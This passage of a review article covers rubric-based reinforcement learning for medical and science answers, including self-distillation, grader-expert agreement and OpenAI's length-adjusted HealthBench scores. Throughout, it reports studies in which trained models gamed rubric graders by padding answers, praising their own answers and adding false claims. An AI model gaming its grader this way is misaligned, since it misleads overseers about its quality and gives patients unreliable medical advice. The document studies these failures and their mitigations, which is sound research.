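If a team knows how its model exploits the grader, it can add criteria against that behaviour. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of instruction following, took this approach. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the models produced stray artifacts and long evaluations of their own answers to get higher scores, and the study added criteria against such behaviour. The same criteria might help in medicine, since Qwen3-4B learned a similar kind of self-praise on HealthBench, but the study did not cover medical or scientific answers. A fixed list of criteria also addresses only the exploits that someone has already noticed.

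*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes updating the rubric during training by comparing pairs of the model's answers and turning the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics to train models that write research reports. The argument for both is that a rubric written in advance can't account for habits that appear only as the model changes.

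Adding criteria during training helped only partly in the medical runs of *Eat Your Precision* described earlier. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, the model trained this way still beat the starting model less than a quarter of the time.

Comparing a model's answers with one another reveals only how they differ. If every answer in a batch is padded, comparing them will not produce a criterion against padding. Comparing the current model's answers with the starting model's would avoid this problem.

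Linking criteria, as in the method of Lv and colleagues described earlier, reduces the credit for one criterion when the answer fails to meet another that the first depends on. This can remove credit that an answer earned on a false basis, but it does not penalize false or needless sentences that no criterion covers.

### Training without a grader

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, removed the grader from training altogether. They use the same difference that the self-internalization gap measures, but as something to train on. The model being trained, called the student, sees only the question and writes one answer. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, sees the question and the rubric. For every position in the student's answer, the teacher calculates which next tokens it would consider likely, and training moves the student's probabilities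 towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ the rubric and $y_{<t}$ the part of the student's answer before position $t$. $T$ is the answer's length, $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and $D$ is a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much they differ.

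Suppose the student has written "If the fever continues," to the parent of the drowsy child. The student would probably recommend a doctor's appointment next. The teacher, which is given the criterion on urgent referral, assigns a higher probability to advising the parent to go to hospital now. The teacher's prediction corrects the student at the point where the advice goes wrong, whereas GRPO gives one score for the whole answer.

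Rezaei and colleagues compared this self-distillation method with GRPO using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, on four Qwen models and on both medical and science questions. GPT-5.4 scored the results against rubrics. Self-distillation gained an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Self-distillation also used about a million fewer grading calls per medical run. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, GRPO roughly matched self-distillation in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and did better in science (39.2 against 35.9).

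Showing the rubric to the starting models raised their medical scores by 43 to 46 points, but self-distillation gave the student only about a fifth of that gain. For models that reason before answering, the researchers had to exclude the reasoning from training, because the teacher, which sees the rubric, openly referred to it in its reasoning in 70 to 73 per cent of medical cases. A student trained on that reasoning would learn to cite criteria it had never seen.

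They also had GPT-5.4 check the facts in one model's answers to 300 HealthBench questions, without using the rubric. GPT-5.4 extracted every verifiable claim and judged each one from its own medical knowledge. The table shows the averages per answer at the start and at the last audited checkpoint.

| Model | Claims | False claims | False share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.8 | 4.8 | 30.5 |
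| GRPO, weak grader | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1 |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1 |

These shares are high partly because the audit also counted claims as false if they were oversimplified or lacked important caveats. Under GRPO, the answers gained about 23 claims, and the number of false claims rose by 12.5, so more than half of the net increase was false. Under self-distillation, about 42 per cent of the net increase was false. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong grader, false claims increased roughly in proportion to the total. Here, with a weak grader, the share of false claims rose as well as their number, so individual claims became less reliable.

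Self-distillation limited the damage, but the number of false claims per answer still nearly doubled. The audit covers one 7-billion-parameter model and omits GRPO with the strong grader, so some of the advantage may come from avoiding GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not have judges compare the answers for overall quality without the rubric. Self-distillation did produce shorter answers, which averaged about 700 tokens at the end of medical training, compared with 1,200 for GRPO with the strong grader. The reasoning models showed no consistent difference in length.

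The audit also provides evidence about the cause of the problem. In self-distillation, the teacher sees the criteria without their weights, and training does not add up points. If answers still grow longer and gain false claims, neither the grader nor the summing of points can fully explain the problem. The rubrics' content probably contributes, because a model given thirty things to include will try to include them, whether or not it has the facts right. Self-distillation also passes on any errors in the rubric. A teacher shown the criterion about "immulcifiers" would probably explain what they do, and the student would learn to give similar explanations.

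## Agreement with human experts, and evidence from released models

Language models made nearly all the judgments about trained models, including the count of false claims in the self-distillation audit, which GPT-5.4 did. If language models share preferences that doctors and scientists don't have, every comparison could be biased in the same direction. Both main studies compared their evaluators with human experts, but only on judging whether an answer met individual criteria.

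### Marks on single criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues used 100 medical and 100 science questions with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. The panel models and both training graders marked the same criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured their agreement with the experts by macro-F1. Each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", gets its own F1 score:

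$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For "met", $P$ is the share of the grader's "met" marks that the experts also gave, and $R$ is the share of the experts' "met" marks that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

Suppose experts find 60 of 100 criteria met. A grader accepts 50 of those 60 and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 40. Its F1 is 83 for "met" and 75 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 79. A grader that accepted every criterion would agree with the experts on 60 of them, but its F1 for "not met" would be 0 and its macro-F1 only 37.5. Macro-F1 therefore penalizes accepting everything more than percentage agreement does.

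| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, "not met" only if all three reject | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' marks confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the worse training grader. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, so the marks don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B. In the strong-grader runs, the panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the newly credited rubric weight. Some of those rejections may be disagreements between equally reliable graders, where experts would sometimes side with GPT-OSS-120B.

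Macro-F1 values near 80 are in the range that HealthBench and PRBench report for agreement between human experts, so a grader may not be able to score much higher. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite the panel's result as support for treating their exploitation rates as lower bounds. But macro-F1 averages over both verdicts and doesn't measure how often experts would uphold a unanimous rejection. In the example above, the experts would have accepted a quarter of the criteria that the grader rejected.

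The experts also marked answers from two GPT-4 models that had not trained on RubricHub, and the questions and rubrics differed from those used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues say the test validates the panel as a rubric grader in general, but not its grading of answers from their training runs. They acknowledge that the panel and the training graders may share faults.

The ByteDance researchers tested their main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on HealthBench's data for checking graders, which contains 60,896 physician labels for 29,511 pairs of an answer and a consensus criterion. They compared the model's judgments with each physician's label separately and measured agreement using balanced F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

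| Theme | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Global health | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Communication | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Context seeking | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hedging | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Health data | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Complex responses | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| All 34 criteria | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another. These values are lower than those in the Scale AI test, but the two tests used different criteria and labels, so the values can't be used to rank the evaluators. GPT-4.1, which marked the HealthBench answers in the Scale AI study, scored 0.71 in HealthBench's own report. That score makes the HealthBench decline under the weak grader somewhat more credible, although GPT-4.1 was marking question-specific criteria in the Scale AI study.

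Physicians agreed least with one another on complex responses, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians also fell furthest below their agreement with one another. The ByteDance researchers argue that imperfect agreement limits how closely appropriateness scores match physicians' views, but doesn't affect the comparison between training methods, because the same model evaluates them all. This argument holds only if the evaluator makes errors about equally often for every method. The summed reward made answers about four times as long, so if DeepSeek-V4-Pro is less reliable on long answers, its scores could overstate or understate the loss in appropriateness.

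Neither study had clinicians or scientists compare answers from before and after training. The rubric-free judges preferred the starting model's medical answers, but nobody has checked whether doctors agree. A judge can mark criteria as accurately as a physician and still weigh completeness against brevity differently. The ByteDance researchers name human studies as a next step.

### Experts comparing research plans

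In the study of research plans by Goel and colleagues, experts compared plans from the model before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's plans. The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts judged each of 100 pairs of plans, with 45 minutes allotted to each judgement. The table shows how often they favoured the trained model's plan.

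| Question | Trained model favoured (%) |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0 |
| Addresses the requirements better | 77.1 |
| Proposes a sounder investigation | 72.5 |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4 |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7 |
| Fewer unnecessary steps and less needless complexity | 36.4 |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the starting model twice.

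This is the best available evidence that rubric-based training can produce scientific writing that experts consider better. The results on the separate questions nevertheless resemble those in medicine, where the trained model's answers became more complete but less concise. The plans covered more of what the task required but also included more that it didn't. The experts thought this tradeoff was worthwhile, whereas the rubric-free judges of medical answers mostly didn't. A researcher can skip an unnecessary experiment in a plan more safely than a parent can skip a paragraph of medical advice.

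The training also had safeguards that the medical runs lacked. A final plan of more than 750 words lost a full point, and because the rubric score ran from 0 to 1, an overlong plan earned nothing even if it met every criterion. In the ByteDance runs, an answer lost at most half a point, and only after thousands of tokens. The cap didn't prevent all padding, because a plan could still include needless steps within 750 words.

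As another safeguard, Goel and colleagues told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking the criteria, because they had found that models small enough for them to run were too lenient. The grader then checked the plan against the seven general guidelines described earlier. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that plans met 12.0 per cent of criteria before training, 19.8 per cent after training without the guidelines and 29.7 per cent after training with the full method. Because Claude's marking also applied the guidelines, the comparison favours the model that trained on them.

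Goel and colleagues also stopped early, choosing the checkpoint at step 100. The training grader's score kept rising, but after about step 120 Claude's score no longer followed it. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the training grader's score. Because of the early checkpoint, the experts never saw the most over-optimised model. Stopping early might not have been enough in the ByteDance medical runs, where most of the loss in appropriateness came within 50 steps.

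Claude and the training grader also disagreed about cost and effort. The training grader's scores for efficiency rose during training, while Claude's fell. The experts agreed with Claude, judging the trained model's plans more needlessly complex. On this point, Claude, the stronger model, detected a real defect that the training grader missed.

Stronger graders also found gains overall. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all graded plans in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. The paper reports a relative improvement of 12 to 22 per cent in its abstract, but 10 to 15 per cent in its results section. The graders used rubrics from the same automated process as the training rubrics, so they could miss the same omissions. No medical expert compared the medical plans.

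Training on medical plans raised scores by 15 per cent for machine-learning goals and by 17.5 per cent for goals from recent preprints. On the preprints, the medically trained model beat the one trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues infer that the models learn what makes a research plan good in general. Another possible explanation is that they learned a style that graders reward in any field. The expert comparison is evidence that style isn't the whole explanation, but it covers only the model trained and tested on machine learning.

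The models were a poor substitute for experts on individual pairs. The majority vote of the three models agreed with the experts' consensus with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). If the models and the experts each chose each plan half the time, they would agree on about 65 per cent of pairs. Averages over hundreds of answers can still be informative, provided the errors don't all favour the same model.

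The experts also marked the plans against the rubric criteria, and tended to accept a criterion even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. They credited 73.8 per cent of criteria for the starting model and 79.8 per cent for the trained one. If clinicians marked as generously, they would accept some of the credit that the Scale AI panel rejects. That wouldn't necessarily make the panel wrong, because its instructions require an answer to meet every part of a criterion.

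Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers gave the best appropriateness score in the ByteDance study, but when Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to reproduce reference plans, its score fell from 12.0 to 3.4 per cent. Another model had written those plans as summaries of published papers, and they were often vague. Fine-tuning is evidently a safe alternative to a rubric reward only if the answers to copy are good.

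### Why OpenAI adjusts health scores for length

Developers of released models rarely publish matched versions with and without rubric-based training, but they do publish test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a related test of how well models serve clinicians. It adds that developers could use long answers to inflate scores without making a model safer or more useful.

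To correct for this, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. It then reports an adjusted score:

$$S_{\text{adj}}=S-b\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

Here $S$ is the ordinary score out of 100, $L$ is the average answer length in characters, and $b$ is the penalty for each additional 500 characters. The penalty is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hardest part, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

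| Model | Average length on HealthBench | HealthBench, unadjusted | HealthBench, adjusted | Consensus, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 95.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. The verbosity tests also add to the Scale AI evidence, which showed only that length and rubric scores rise together during training. OpenAI changed the verbosity of finished models, and scores rose with verbosity, even on rubrics that physicians wrote. Some of the extra text was presumably useful, so part of the increase was deserved.

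The same adjustment would remove most of the gain in the Scale AI medical run with the strong grader. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 31.6 while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. With OpenAI's penalty, the scores become about 21.0 and 23.0, so the gain shrinks from 10.2 points to 2.0. This estimate is rough because OpenAI estimated the penalty on much stronger models, which may gain more from additional text. The formula also doesn't work for very long answers. At 11,700 characters, the average under the ByteDance study's summed reward, the penalty would be 58 points, more than that model's entire score.

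Length made almost no difference to the consensus scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest answers and still scored 95.8. Longer answers can therefore remain appropriate, at least up to about 4,000 characters, and length alone is not evidence that a model has exploited a rubric. Answers also did not grow steadily longer from one model to the next. GPT-5.4's answers were little more than half as long as GPT-5.1's, though its unadjusted score was 8.5 points lower. The system card's account of training mentions reinforcement learning for reasoning but not health rubrics, so it gives no basis for attributing GPT-5.1's long answers to a rubric reward.

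On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 before the length adjustment and 3.7 points higher after it. GPT-5.5's answers were about 500 characters longer, which by this adjustment accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the gain.

Later comparisons also adjusted for length. The software company Vellum lists adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 could have scored lower than Fable 5 because its answers were longer or because they were worse, and the adjusted scores alone don't show which.

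### OpenAI's reports on false claims

The system card also reports on factual errors in ChatGPT conversations, not limited to health, that users had flagged as containing such errors. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 per cent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

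An example shows how this can happen, if the 23 per cent means a lower error rate. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being false. About 40 per cent of such answers contain an error. If the chance per claim falls by 23 per cent but the number of claims rises to between 12 and 13, about 39 per cent still do. The trained models in the medical studies also made more claims per answer, but their individual claims did not become more accurate. OpenAI's figures don't show why GPT-5.5 made more claims.

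OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. OpenAI says more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health questions each week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI says free ChatGPT health errors fell 71 percent* (2026) notes that the claims of improvement rest on internal evaluations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the model outscored GPT-4o and physician-written answers in all five categories of OpenAI's own comparison.

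These claims come from the model's developer, and the press reports contain no independent measurements. If the claims are right, a widely used model improved in both accuracy and completeness, which the Scale AI model did not. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Instant differ in many ways besides any use of rubrics, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a rubric reward.

The Decoder also reports that the rate of incorrect health statements fell by 71 per cent in two months. Answers would need to contain about three and a half times as many statements as before for the number of incorrect statements per answer to stay the same.
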